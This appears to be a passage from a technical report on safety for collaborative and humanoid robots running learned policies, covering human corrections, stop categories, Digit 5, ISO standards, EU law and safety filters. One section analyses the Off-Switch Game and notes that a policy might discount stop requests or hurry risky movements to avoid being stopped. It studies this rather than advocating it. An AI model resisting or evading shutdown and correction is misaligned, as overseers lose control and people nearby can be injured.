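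In many such systems, a person takes over by remote control, which interrupts the policy and requires skill. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) instead lets the person nudge the arm gently while the policy keeps running. The system records the difference between what the policy was doing and what the person changed, and trains a second policy to supply that difference:

**movement = original policy's output + learned correction**

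The second policy also receives force readings, which help with contact tasks. With few corrections, the method raised success rates by over 50% on two tasks, flipping a book and fitting a belt. It also did better than retraining the original policy, whether from scratch or from its existing parameters. Because the correction is separate, a factory engineer can also limit its size or switch it off.

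*π∗0.6* (2025) combines corrections with the robot's own experience. Its training method, RECAP, also trains a value function, which estimates how well a task is going. The software uses these estimates to label recorded movements as better or worse than expected, and the policy takes the label as an extra input. In operation, the system can set the label to "better" to steer the policy toward better movements. Unlike plain imitation, this approach can use failed attempts as well as good ones.

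#### When people choose to intervene

The timing of a correction also carries information. Someone who lets the arm move for three seconds before stopping it was presumably content with the first two. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) tested this idea on 876 corrections from 120 people.

The method turns each correction into pairs of better and worse behaviour. It treats the corrected movement as better than the one it replaced, but not necessarily ideal. Wang tried two assumptions about the robot's behaviour before the person intervened. The first was that it got steadily worse. The second was that it improved up to some point and then deteriorated, which required the software to estimate when it peaked.

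The corrected movements were most useful for inferring the person's goal, while the period before them was good for forecasting when a person would intervene. Combining the two worked well for both tasks, even for people whose data the model had not seen. A robot that can forecast a correction could slow down or ask a question before the assembler has to push. But in these recordings people paused the robot before correcting it, so the results may not carry over to a shove mid-movement. People also sometimes intervene when the robot would have succeeded, so forecasting a correction doesn't necessarily mean forecasting a failure.

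### How long should a correction last?

The same push can have very different lasting effects, depending on what the system does with it:

| What the push changes | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|
| The arm's position, under impedance control | Until the person lets go |
| The output of a steered policy | The current movement |
| The weights in a planner's cost | The rest of the task, or longer if the system saves them |
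| The parameters of a learned policy | Every later run, on every robot that uses them |

The person who pushes usually can't tell which of these will happen. An assembler who moves the arm around a coffee cup does not want it to keep avoiding that spot after the cup is gone. Bajcsy and colleagues left open when a robot should apply what it has learned to later tasks. Losey and colleagues add that preferences differ between people and can change from day to day. A left-handed assembler's corrections could make the arm awkward for whoever works the next shift.

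Corrections should probably expire at the end of the task unless somebody chooses to keep them. Cui and colleagues' system had a simple version of this, a button for cancelling the latest spoken correction once it had served its purpose. A robot could also save each worker's preferences, such as handover height, within a range that an engineer has already checked.

Anyone working at the bench should be able to make a correction that lasts for one movement, provided the speed and force limits stay in place. Fewer people should be able to make lasting changes. ISO 10218:2025 counts the task program as part of the collaborative application, so a push that permanently alters the robot's path changes something the builder has already assessed. The assembler can propose such a change by making the correction, but whoever is responsible for the application should decide whether to keep it. If the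 change involves a retrained policy, the policy has to be validated again before that decision. ISO already calls for password protection of safety function settings, and no spoken or physical correction should be able to change them.

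## When is stopping safe?

An assembler who can't correct a robot in time can still stop it. Stopping is nearly always the right choice when the robot is behind a fence, because nobody is touching it. When someone has a hand under the gripper or is carrying the other end of a part, whether stopping is safe depends on how the robot stops and what holds its weight afterwards.

### Three kinds of stop

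IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories:

| Category | How the robot slows down | Motor power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once, and brakes or friction stop the arm | Off |
| 1 | The motors bring the arm to rest under control | Off once the arm is still |
| 2 | The motors bring the arm to rest under control | On, so the motors can hold the arm in place or move it again |

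Most factory arms have spring-loaded brakes that lock the joints when the power goes off, so the arm stays up. A category 0 stop depends on the fewest parts, since no software has to work. But each joint brakes separately, so the gripper may swing off its planned path. A category 1 stop can keep the gripper on the path, but the controller must keep working until the arm stops.

An emergency stop, which a person triggers, must be category 0 or 1. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 required it to override every other control, cut power to the motors and stay in force until somebody reset it by hand. A protective stop may also be category 2 if a safety function checks that the arm stays still. The robot held in a monitored standstill until the assembler leaves the shared space is in a category 2 protective stop.

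The emergency button offers little protection against a first impact, which is usually over before anyone can notice the danger and press the button, but it is useful for whatever happens after the impact.

Resetting an emergency stop must not itself restart the robot; a person must then give a separate start command. After a monitored standstill, the robot may resume by itself once the space is clear. In both cases the scene may have changed during the stop. If someone has moved the arm 30 cm and the controller still pulls it towards the old position with a stiffness of 200 N/m, the arm restarts with a force of 60 N. The controller should therefore start from the arm's current position. A learned policy should also discard any movements it queued before the stop and compute new ones from a new image.

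### When a stop leaves the person worse off

Suppose the arm has come down on the assembler's hand and somebody presses the stop button. The power cuts out and the brakes lock the arm in place. If the arm has stopped 2 mm into the tissue, it keeps pressing with about 150 N, based on ISO's stiffness figure for the hand, and no command can reduce that force while the power is off.

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 required that people be able to move the joints without motor power in an emergency, and that one person be able to do it alone where practicable. Makers usually provide a brake release for this, but gravity pulls the arm down as soon as the brake opens. If the arm from the earlier worked example is stretched out level with its far end resting on a trapped hand, the hand carries about half the weight of the 16 kg of moving parts plus all of the 2 kg payload, or roughly 100 N. Somebody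 should therefore support the arm before anyone releases the brake. That is hard for an assembler working alone with one hand trapped, so the free hand must be able to reach the release and lift the arm.

A category 2 stop would leave the motors powered, so they could lift the arm off the hand. The controller that Lippi and colleagues built similarly moves the robot away after accidental contact. But the software has to determine which direction is away, and backing off from a hand on the bench could push the arm's elbow into somebody's chest. An engineer can work out a safe retreat in advance for a fixed station, but this is much harder for a mobile arm.

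Suppose a robot and an assembler are carrying a 20 kg panel together, each supporting half its weight, about 100 N. If the robot's gripper opens when it loses power, the assembler suddenly has to hold the whole panel, most of it out of reach. The 2011 edition required that a loss of power not create a hazard, and designers commonly meet this requirement with grippers that stay closed without power, using a spring or a self-locking screw. The panel then stays up, but a sudden halt can still wrench the wrists of someone walking with it. A gentler controlled stop reduces this risk but lengthens the stopping distance.

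A gripper that keeps hold of a panel will also keep hold of a finger caught in it, which conflicts with Franklin's reading of the ISO guidance on freeing trapped people. The builder has to resolve this for each application. A gripper for heavy panels can hold on firmly if its shape keeps fingers out of the gap. A gripper that hands over screwdrivers can have a weak spring, because a dropped screwdriver does less harm than a crushed finger.

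A weak grip also works well when an object is halfway through a handover. With the friction figures from the handover experiments, a gripper that squeezes a 1 kg housing with 10 N barely holds it. If the gripper freezes at that force, the assembler can lift the housing out with about 20 N, half to carry the weight and half to overcome friction. If it freezes at 50 N, the same lift takes about 60 N, and the housing comes free with a jerk. The general rule about power loss applies here, but it doesn't specify a grip force.

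### Robots that fall when the power goes off

In all of these cases, the robot is assumed to stay upright when it stops. A two-legged robot stands only because its motors keep correcting its balance. Cutting power to the motors, as the 2011 rule requires for an emergency stop, can make it fall.

In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report by a study group of the engineering body IEEE, Prather and Keller (2025) put the average humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg and note that nearly all have a hard shell. They warn that a humanoid that fails badly could fall on someone and trap them. Agility's Digit 5 is much heavier, at 129 kg and about 181 cm tall, according to MoveTheNeedle.news (*Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand*, 2026).

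If the robot's centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, a fall releases roughly 129 × 9.8 × 0.9, or about 1,100 joules. That is about 700 times ISO's limit for a brief blow to the chest, which corresponds to about 1.6 joules in the tissue. A person underneath would absorb only part of that energy, and a robot whose knees fold would lose some of it in its joints, but no padding or speed limit on the arms will close a gap that large. If the robot toppled without bending, its head would land 1.8 m from its feet. The separation distance in the earlier worked example was about 1 m, which is enough for an arm that stays upright after braking but too little for a robot that may fall.

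Existing standards leave gaps for robots that balance actively, according to a notice from the British trade body MTA about a proposed new standard. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes these robots. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and their integration but not the risks of a robot moving about. ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial sites.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include two-legged and four-legged robots, and wheeled robots that balance. The standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it won't cover shops or homes. It also leaves out robots whose travel is solely under an operator's control, which may exempt some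 of the humanoids that people now steer remotely. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and a separate Part 2 will cover the applications that builders make from it. The hardest questions about contact between robots and people probably concern these applications, as they did with ordinary robot arms.

ISO lists Part 1 as a committee draft out for consultation (stage 30.20), so it still needs a wider vote and final approval. Novanta, which takes part in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 and is scheduled to take three years, which points to the middle of 2028. Agility also contributes to the group. It is reasonable to involve makers because they know these machines best, but they are helping to write the standard that their own products will have to meet.

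### How Digit learned to sit down

Agility Robotics needed to redesign how its Digit robot stops because an earlier safety measure had created a new way for the robot to hurt someone. The company's *Built for the Real World* recounts that the third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, and found that Digit fell over when the controller and the robot lost communication.

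The next version of Digit had an onboard safety controller, a dedicated computer that could step in if the main software made a mistake. It also had a category 1 stop, which brought Digit to a controlled halt before cutting power, including when it lost communication. Customers' staff could intervene using a pendant. Agility Robotics still judged these measures insufficient to guarantee people's safety, and every Digit it deployed worked behind barriers.

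Agility unveiled its Digit 5 robot in September 2026. The press release, quoted in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026), describes the robot as watching for people and "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". In the promotional video, described in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026), it drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. This posture is sensible, although both writers make fun of it, because a robot that is already low has less height to fall from, and cutting its power does little harm if it is resting stably.

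Sitting down takes the robot time, though. If it took two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 3.2 m before the robot was down. Someone who stepped round a corner 2 m away would reach the robot while it was still balancing. Standing still may then be the better response, provided the balance control keeps working. The choice between the three responses therefore depends on how early the sensors detect a person and how fast the robot can sit.

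Digit 5 also gives visual and audible warnings before it moves, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), which adds that legged humanoids remain less predictable and riskier near people than similar machines on wheels. A manager can halt a robot instantly with a pendant from the safety company FORT Robotics, according to Koetsier's *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (2026). Because the robot stands on two legs, an instant halt must still leave it balanced or lower it to the floor.

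Agility Robotics aims for "cooperative safety", which it defines as working in the same space as people, at a safe distance, without barriers. Speaking for Agility in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, Melonee Wise reserved the word "collaborative" for a person and a robot touching the same piece at the same time. In this report's terms, Digit 5 is designed for something closer to speed and separation monitoring than to power and force limiting, so it is still not a partner for the screwdriver job.

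#### What has been certified

Agility's statements about cooperative safety have varied. Wise said in the Tech Briefs article that no humanoid had achieved it. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, the company said it had solved the problem for its next robot. In November 2026, two months after the launch, MoveTheNeedle.news still described it as a development objective. Early customers are due to get Digit 5 in the first half of 2027.

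An earlier Digit passed an outside inspection in November 2025, and Pearl reports that Agility promoted the inspection as "OSHA-recognized". OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, recognises private testing laboratories but does not approve robots, so the phrase probably describes the laboratory. That Digit belonged to a generation that worked behind barriers, so its pass is weak evidence of how Digit 5 behaves when someone walks up to it. Neither Claims Journal nor MoveTheNeedle.news reports a certificate for Digit 5's work near people, and nobody can certify it to ISO 25785-1 while that standard is a draft.

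Agility also cites more than 65,000 hours of operation. Even if no dangerous failures occurred in that time, which the company has not shown, the usual statistical rule would only support a dangerous failure rate below about one in 22,000 hours. Performance level d requires a rate below one in a million hours. Engineers normally calculate a performance level from the design and the failure rates of its components, because field hours accumulate too slowly. Barriers also kept these robots away from people, so their hours are weak evidence about safety when robots and people share a floor.

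### Would a robot want to be stopped?

Engineers put the stop button outside the policy so that stopping doesn't depend on what the policy computes. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) instead analyses how a robot that reasons about its goals would respond to an off switch. The robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person what it intends and wait, leaving them free to switch it off.

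Let U be the value of the action to the person, where switching off has value zero. Acting at once is worth the average of U over everything the robot thinks possible. If the person always decides correctly, they will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. Waiting for their decision is then worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the value of acting at once or switching off. Waiting is strictly better than both whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

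Suppose the robot is about to lower the housing onto the bench. It estimates an 80% chance that the assembler wants this, in which case lowering has a value of 2, and a 20% chance that a cable lies underneath, in which case lowering has a value of −3. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.0. Waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, because the assembler stops the arm if there is a cable.

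People make mistakes, however. If the assembler makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case, waiting is worth 1.6 (1 − e) − 0.6 e, which falls below 1.0 once e exceeds 27%. The robot's tolerance for error shrinks as it becomes more certain:

| Robot's confidence that the action is wanted | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, if the person never errs | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
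|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.00 | 1.60 | 27% |
| 98% | 1.90 | 1.96 | 3% |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0% |

A robot that is completely certain gains nothing from waiting and loses something if the person errs at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same tension with a more realistic model of error, in which people go wrong most often when the options are nearly equal. They conclude that designers should keep robots suitably uncertain about what people want. But the robot's certainty may be misplaced. A robot that is wrongly 98% sure there is no cable has just as much reason to carry on as one that is right.

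The argument is hardly relevant to whether a fixed arm with a hard-wired button stops, because the button cuts power to the motors however certain the policy is. Most current robot policies also don't make this calculation, since they mainly imitate demonstrations. The argument matters more for requests that go through software, such as a spoken "wait" or a gentle push, because a policy can discount them. It could also matter before anyone reaches the button. If training scores every stop as a failed run, a policy may learn to avoid stops by keeping clear of people, which is welcome, or by finishing a risky movement before they can react.

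The game also sets the value of switching off at zero, which is often wrong, as the cases above show. Switching off can drop a panel on somebody's foot or a 129 kg robot on their legs. A robot that took those risks into account might have a good reason to delay a power cut for two seconds. But it would be dangerous to let the policy make that judgement each time, because it could also delay a stop for a bad reason. Somebody may lose a finger if the robot ignores a stop, whereas a needless stop usually just means restarting the robot.

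Engineers can instead decide beforehand that the stop button starts a fixed lowering routine, which the policy cannot change, and that a timer cuts the power when the routine should have finished. Even then, a safe stop is harder to guarantee for a balancing robot than for a fixed arm. The timer will cut the power whatever the policy computes, but the robot will come down gently only if its sensors, motors and balance software keep working for the two seconds before that.

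## Where do learned policies conflict with the safety standards?

A timer that cuts a robot's power works the same way whether a script or a learned policy moves the arm. The rest of the safety assessment depends more on how the robot chooses its movements. Engineers developed the standards around arms that repeat a program, and the standards require builders to work out what an arm could do before anyone works beside it.

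### How a builder approves an application

In most cases, no authority inspects a robot workstation before it goes into use. The company that builds the application, which ISO calls the integrator, assesses the risks and takes responsibility for the result. ISO 10218:2025 leaves the method to ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing machine risks, and Hartmann and colleagues explain that it adds the inputs specific to robots. The process runs roughly as follows:

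1. Define the application, including the tools, workpieces, task program and space, and who will use it.
2. List the tasks people will do there and the misuse the builder can reasonably foresee. The 2011 edition named 10 kinds of task. The new one names 22, including commissioning, software integration and changes to the application.
3. Identify each possible contact, with the body part, the type of contact, and the force and pressure.
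4. Reduce the risks, first by changing the design, then with guards and safety functions, and only then with warnings and training.
5. Check the result, which for power and force limiting includes measuring forces and pressures.
6. Record the safety functions, their response times and the contact data in the instruction handbook.
7. After a change, repeat every step that it affects.

#### The screwdriver task with a script

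The tasks at the bench include fetching, passing and holding, as well as refilling the rack and picking up a dropped screw from under the arm. Foreseeable misuse might include leaning across the arm's path or hanging a different screwdriver in the rack. The engineer then runs the program slowly and might find six places where the arm could touch somebody. The worst is the gap between the housing and the bench, where the arm could trap a hand.

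The engineer makes the arm present the handle first, rounds the gripper's edges, keeps the path below face height and sets the monitored speed near the bench to 0.32 m/s. The engineer then watches the program at speed in ISO 10218's optional high-speed manual mode, holding a three-position switch that stops the arm if the engineer lets go or squeezes hard, and then measures the force at the six places. If somebody later moves the rack by 5 cm, the engineer checks the new path and measures again wherever it creates a new contact.

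#### The same task with a learned policy

If the builder replaces the script with a vision-language-action model, the arm can find a screwdriver anywhere on the bench and respond to "hand me the small one". But people can then ask for anything, so the list of foreseeable misuse grows. An assembler might tell the arm to pass a knife, or to press a part down while their fingers are under it. ISO covers only misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee, but for a robot that takes spoken requests, that includes many unsafe ones.

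When a learned policy controls the arm, the engineer can no longer trace its path, because the arm may take a different one next time. A run in high-speed manual mode shows only what the arm did on that run. The force sensor still works, but the engineer has to guess where to put it. The developer may also release new weights every few weeks, and each release raises the question of which validation steps to repeat.

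### What the standards require of the task program

The standards apply the required performance level, d for this arm, to the safety functions, so a builder does not have to prove that the program moving the arm is free of mistakes. A monitored speed limit stops the arm above 0.32 m/s whether the command came from a wrongly typed height in a script or from a model with three billion parameters. If the safety functions keep every contact within the limits, the arm will not hit anyone too hard even when the policy is wrong.

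The reply also shows why comparing a policy's error rate directly with level d is misleading. Level d is a requirement for the monitor, and an excessive speed would hurt someone only if the monitor failed too.

However, safety functions protect only against hazards they can detect from what they measure, usually speed, force and position. They can't detect from these measurements that the gripper is holding a screwdriver tip-first, or that it is about to release a housing above someone's foot. The engineer also sets the limits based on the risk assessment. A limit of 0.32 m/s is suitable where a blunt gripper could trap a hand, but it is far too high for an exposed screwdriver tip. The task program therefore doesn't have to be reliable, but the engineer has to know enough about what it might do to set the right limits. This is presumably one reason ISO counts the program as part of the application.

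### The assumptions behind the assessment

#### The builder knows the movements in advance

A learned policy's movements vary from run to run. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers, and fixing those numbers wouldn't make the arm repeat itself exactly, because the camera image is never the same twice. In the box-handover trials that Marra and colleagues published in 2026, even the best version of the robot sometimes let go when it should have held on, so a person working with it could not be sure how it would respond to a tug.

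Policies can also act on old information. Gao and colleagues note that a target can go out of date before the robot acts on it, because people and objects keep moving while the robot senses and computes. The 2026 system that switches between legible and direct motion took about five seconds to compute a movement, long enough for an assembler to put a hand in the way.

The conflict between learned policies and the safety standards is mostly only apparent, because a monitored working area and a monitored speed confine the robot arm without anyone having to predict its path. But the arm may have to move more slowly under a learned policy. With a scripted motion, the engineer can allow 1.2 m/s on a stretch where the arm could hit only a forearm that is free to move away. If a learned policy might trap a hand anywhere along the reach, the arm has to stay at 0.32 m/s throughout, and moving 60 cm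 takes nearly two seconds instead of half a second.

#### The builder can list and measure the contacts

Learned policies do conflict with the standards here, because it takes a very large number of runs to show that unlisted contacts are rare. Suppose the engineer watches 300 runs and the arm never touches anything that isn't on the list. If the runs are independent and resemble normal use, the engineer can be 95% confident only that unlisted contacts happen in fewer than about 1% of runs (3 divided by the number of runs). With 480 handovers in a shift, that could still mean nearly five a shift. Showing that they happen less than once a year, at 250 shifts a year, would take 360,000 runs without one, or 250 days of continuous running at one run a minute.

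The people in those runs may also differ from the people who later work there. Marra's policy worked fairly well with people who weren't in its training data, but a worker in thick gloves, or one in a wheelchair whose face is level with the gripper, may resemble nobody in that data. Gao and colleagues warn more generally that a learned skill may fail when the task, the surroundings or the robot's body changes.

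A builder can avoid much of the problem by choosing what to measure from the layout of the bench instead of the robot's path. The engineer measures every surface that a hand could be pressed against, at the highest speed the monitor allows and in the posture where the arm's effective mass is greatest. Hartmann and colleagues suggest using simulation to find critical points before measuring them, and a simulator could run a learned policy thousands of times. They also explain that ISO's table of verification methods, binding in 2011, is now only guidance, which leaves room for such an approach. This should be manageable for one bench with a rack and a housing, but probably not for an arm on wheels that works at a different table every hour.

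#### The builder knows the tool and the load

If the policy picks up the wrong object, the extra weight has little effect on the speed limit. Raising the payload from 2 to 4 kg increases the arm's effective mass from 10 to 12 kg and lowers the speed limit for a trapped hand from 0.32 to 0.30 m/s. The builder can therefore set the limit by assuming the heaviest load the arm can lift.

The object's shape matters far more than its mass. If the policy holds the screwdriver by the handle and presents the tip, the speed limit for a trapped hand drops below 0.03 m/s. No job could run at that speed, so the builder can't assume the worst case. The learned policy therefore does conflict with the standards over contact area, although the conflict over mass is only apparent. The practical solution is to restrict what the arm can pick up, for example with a gripper that fits only one tool holder, or with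 a sleeve that covers the tip until the assembler takes the tool. Both restrictions reduce the flexibility that made the learned policy attractive.

#### Changes are occasional

An engineer who compares two versions of a script can see that only the rack position has changed. Two versions of a learned policy may differ in millions of weights, and comparing them doesn't show which movements have changed. An update that improves the robot's grip on small screws might also alter how close its elbow comes to a person's face.

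How much the builder has to repeat depends on what the first assessment relied on. Force measurements taken at the highest monitored speed still hold for the new weights if the tools and surroundings stay the same. But the builder has to repeat any check that relied on the policy's behaviour, such as whether it presents the handle first or lets go at the right time. The conflict is therefore partly real, and it could be expensive. Hartmann and colleagues already expect the new measurement and documentation rules to lengthen commissioning and raise engineering costs, even for simpler applications.

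Gao and colleagues also treat releasing new weights and activating them on a robot as separate steps. A factory could therefore keep its robots on an old version until it has finished its checks, even if the developer releases a new one every month.

#### Failure rates are calculable

Performance level d means a rate of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Suppose a speed monitor has two channels, either of which can stop the arm. Each channel fails dangerously about once in 100,000 hours, a failure rate λ of 10⁻⁵ per hour. A test every T = 2,000 hours finds any failed channel, which is then repaired.

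1. One channel or the other fails at a rate of 2λ.
2. On average, T/2 hours remain until the next test, so the chance that the second channel also fails in that time is about λT/2.
3. Both channels therefore fail at a rate of 2λ × λT/2 = λ²T, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.
4. If 2% of failures disable both channels at once, for example through a shared power supply, they add 0.02λ, which is another 2 × 10⁻⁷.

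The total is 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one dangerous failure in 2.5 million hours, which is within level d.

This calculation doesn't work for a neural network. A network's mistakes come mainly from unfamiliar inputs rather than worn parts, and a second copy would make the same mistake on the same image, so the share of failures that disable both channels would be close to 100%. Testing in use is too slow to replace the calculation. Demonstrating level d takes about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. If the weights are updated every month, about 4,100 robots would have to run day and night to reach that total between updates.

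A learned model conflicts with the safety standards when it performs the safety function itself, for example by deciding from a camera image whether a person is close enough for the arm to slow down. A policy that only moves the arm does not conflict with them, because nobody has to calculate its failure rate.

#### Contact is accidental

ISO/TS 15066 lists contact that is part of the job alongside accidental contact and contact caused by a fault, although engineers often think of the force limits as rules for accidents. Handovers need forces far below the limits for the hand, so they don't actually conflict with the standard.

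Learned policies conflict with the safety standards when the robot has to press on something deliberately. An arm that should never push against anything can stop at the first unexpected force. But if the arm has to push a part into a housing with 60 N, its stopping threshold must be higher than that, and a trapped finger would be pressed with at least 60 N before the arm stopped. That force is still within the limit for a broad contact, but at an edge it could exceed the pressure limit.

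### Robots outside the factory

ISO 10218 covers industrial workplaces. It excludes homes, medical uses, healthcare and aids for people with physical impairments. It also excludes hazards that arise when the public or non-working adults have access, so an assessment for trained assemblers doesn't cover a family visiting on an open day. Laboratory automation counts as industrial, even if the laboratory handles medical samples.

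ISO 13482 covers some of the remaining cases. Its 2014 edition covers three kinds of personal care robot: mobile servants, physical assistants such as powered exoskeletons, and machines that carry people. It treats touching a person as part of the service, but it predates the force and pressure table in ISO/TS 15066. The revision extends the scope to service robots in general, including professional ones. Medical devices remain under their own rules, so a robot that steadies a frail person could fall under either set, depending on what its maker says it is for.

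These boundaries suit machines built for one job. A general-purpose humanoid might pass screwdrivers in a factory one day and carry cups to hotel guests the next, with the same body and model weights. In the factory, ISO 10218 would apply to the arm's work and ISO 25785-1, once finished, to the robot's balance, but neither would apply in the hotel. This problem existed before learned policies, but they make it more common because a new instruction may be enough to change the robot's job.

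### European law

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. In December 2026, the 2006 Machinery Directive still sets the binding rules for new machines in the European Union. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces it on 20 January 2027. Some older guides give 14 January, but IBF Solutions lists the official correction.

#### Machines with self-evolving behaviour

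The regulation has special requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must not let them act beyond their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machines at all times so that they stay safe. Where relevant, such a machine must also tell operators what it is going to do and why. ISO 10218 apparently has no such requirement.

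A monitored working area can keep a robot within its movement space, but keeping it to its task is harder. An arm that passes a knife when someone asks for a screwdriver has stayed within its space but arguably gone beyond its task, and a speed or force monitor would not stop it. The regulation also calls for particular attention to preventing any machine from dropping or throwing a piece it is holding. European law therefore seems to require more of the whole control system than limits on speed and force.

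It isn't clear which robots count as self-evolving, because the regulation doesn't define the term, as the testing company Intertek (2025) points out. It might cover only machines that keep learning in use, or also those whose models learned before delivery and then stayed fixed. The first reading fits the word "evolving" better, and it would exempt a policy whose weights change only when the developer releases an update. But a builder who relies on that reading takes a legal risk until the authorities or courts settle the question.

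Whether a learned component performs a safety function also affects who checks the machine. According to the European Parliament's summary, an outside body must assess six categories of product, including safety components that have self-evolving behaviour and use machine learning. A learned person detector that signals the arm to slow down might fall into that category, but a policy that only moves the arm wouldn't, because it doesn't perform a safety function.

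The regulation is less strict about updates. A change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer didn't plan it, it creates or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures, such as a guard that can't be added without changing the safety control system. New weights usually wouldn't count if the manufacturer had planned for updates and the existing safety functions still contained the risks. But machines and operators may not change settings or rules where this could create a hazard, even during a learning phase, so an assembler's correction must not be able to raise a speed limit.

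#### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, would have added its own requirements for high-risk AI in machines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removes most of them. It moves machinery to a part of the act where only a few articles apply directly, and it requires the European Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. The new rules must apply by 2 August 2028, according to the wording reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety in standards work, describes the change as a late and long-disputed addition.

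The amendments also redefine "safety component". An AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and the preamble excludes systems meant solely for automation or convenience. A policy that fetches screwdrivers seems to fit that exclusion, but the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people, whatever its purpose. A builder who wants to keep the policy outside the definition would therefore have to show that the other safety measures make its failures harmless. The act's other conditions also affect whether a system counts as high-risk.

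In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue that the change leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why. Manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee.

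Their concern about the interim is fair, but "limbo" goes too far, because the Machinery Regulation's own safety requirements apply from January 2027. For self-evolving machines, these include recording data on the software's safety-related decisions and keeping it for a year. This may help the forklift driver if the braking system counts as self-evolving, which again depends on the missing definition. The amendments also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for other products, to August 2028.

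In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, expects manufacturers to need only one conformity assessment instead of two. But it says the real effect will depend on what the Commission writes, and that no harmonised machinery standard yet deals with AI. ISO 10218:2025 doesn't fill that gap. Hartmann and colleagues describe an annex that matches the standard's clauses to the outgoing directive, so a builder with a self-evolving machine will have to show separately how it meets the new requirements.

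### The United States

American builders work with nearly the same technical rules. The United States adopts ISO 10218 as R15.06, and Canada adopts it as Z434. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), new versions of both were expected later that year, and the American one is dated 2025. The assumptions about known movements, contacts and tools therefore apply there too.

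R15.06 is a voluntary standard, and the federal workplace regulator, OSHA, has no rule specifically for robots. OSHA can still act against an employer that fails to protect workers from a recognised serious hazard, and a published standard can help to show that the hazard was recognised. The employer's general duty is the same whether the robot runs a learned policy or a script.

### AI inside a safety function

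ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, have begun to address learned models that affect a safety function. Their 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, sorts AI by how it is used. A model may be part of the safety function, or engineers may use it only to develop one. A model outside the function may still affect it indirectly, or be separate enough to have no effect.

The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing functional-safety standards are enough for the first. The second needs additional methods to be acceptable, and engineers can identify them. For the third, no known set of methods is sufficient. A small, fixed model with a few well-understood inputs might belong in the first class. A large neural network that looks for people in camera images is at best in the second, and its developers would have to show that their additional methods work.

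A technical report gives information but sets no requirements. The follow-up project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a three-part technical specification covering requirements, guidance and examples. A specification ranks below a full standard, but this one would at least give a builder and an outside assessor the same questions to work from.

A policy kept out of the safety function isn't necessarily separate from it in the report's sense, because the policy can still affect how often the safety function has to act. A speed monitor that stops a scripted arm once a month might stop an arm running a learned policy twenty times a shift, and each of those stops depends on the monitor working.

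## Can a separate safety layer make a learned policy safe enough?

The arm could avoid most of those twenty stops if another program, called a safety filter, checked each movement before the motors carried it out. The policy proposes a movement, and the filter passes it on, slows it down, alters it or stops the arm. The filter needs data on where the arm and the people are and how fast they can move, but not on what a screwdriver is for, so it can be simple enough for engineers to prove how it will behave. Nobody can do that for a policy with three billion parameters.

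The filters described here are research software, so a builder would still need a certified speed or distance monitor underneath.

### A stop that is always ready

One kind of filter, a shield, lets the arm move only while a safe way of stopping is available. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built one that brings the arm to rest before a person could touch it. Their policy chooses a new target five times a second, and the shield runs 250 times a second. Slightly simplified, each cycle works like this:

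1. The shield takes the next 4 milliseconds of the path to the policy's target.
2. It adds a braking manoeuvre that would bring the arm to rest further along the same path.
3. It calculates all the space the arm could occupy until then, and all the space a person could reach in that time if no joint moves faster than 2 m/s.
4. If the two spaces don't overlap, the arm carries out the 4 milliseconds of movement. If they do, it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

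The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe, and takes each step only after the shield has checked a stopping motion that can follow it. The proof therefore holds whatever the policy proposes. In the earlier separation example, where the robot moves at 1 m/s, the shield would have to start braking when a hand in the arm's path is about 75 cm away, plus an allowance for measurement errors and delays.

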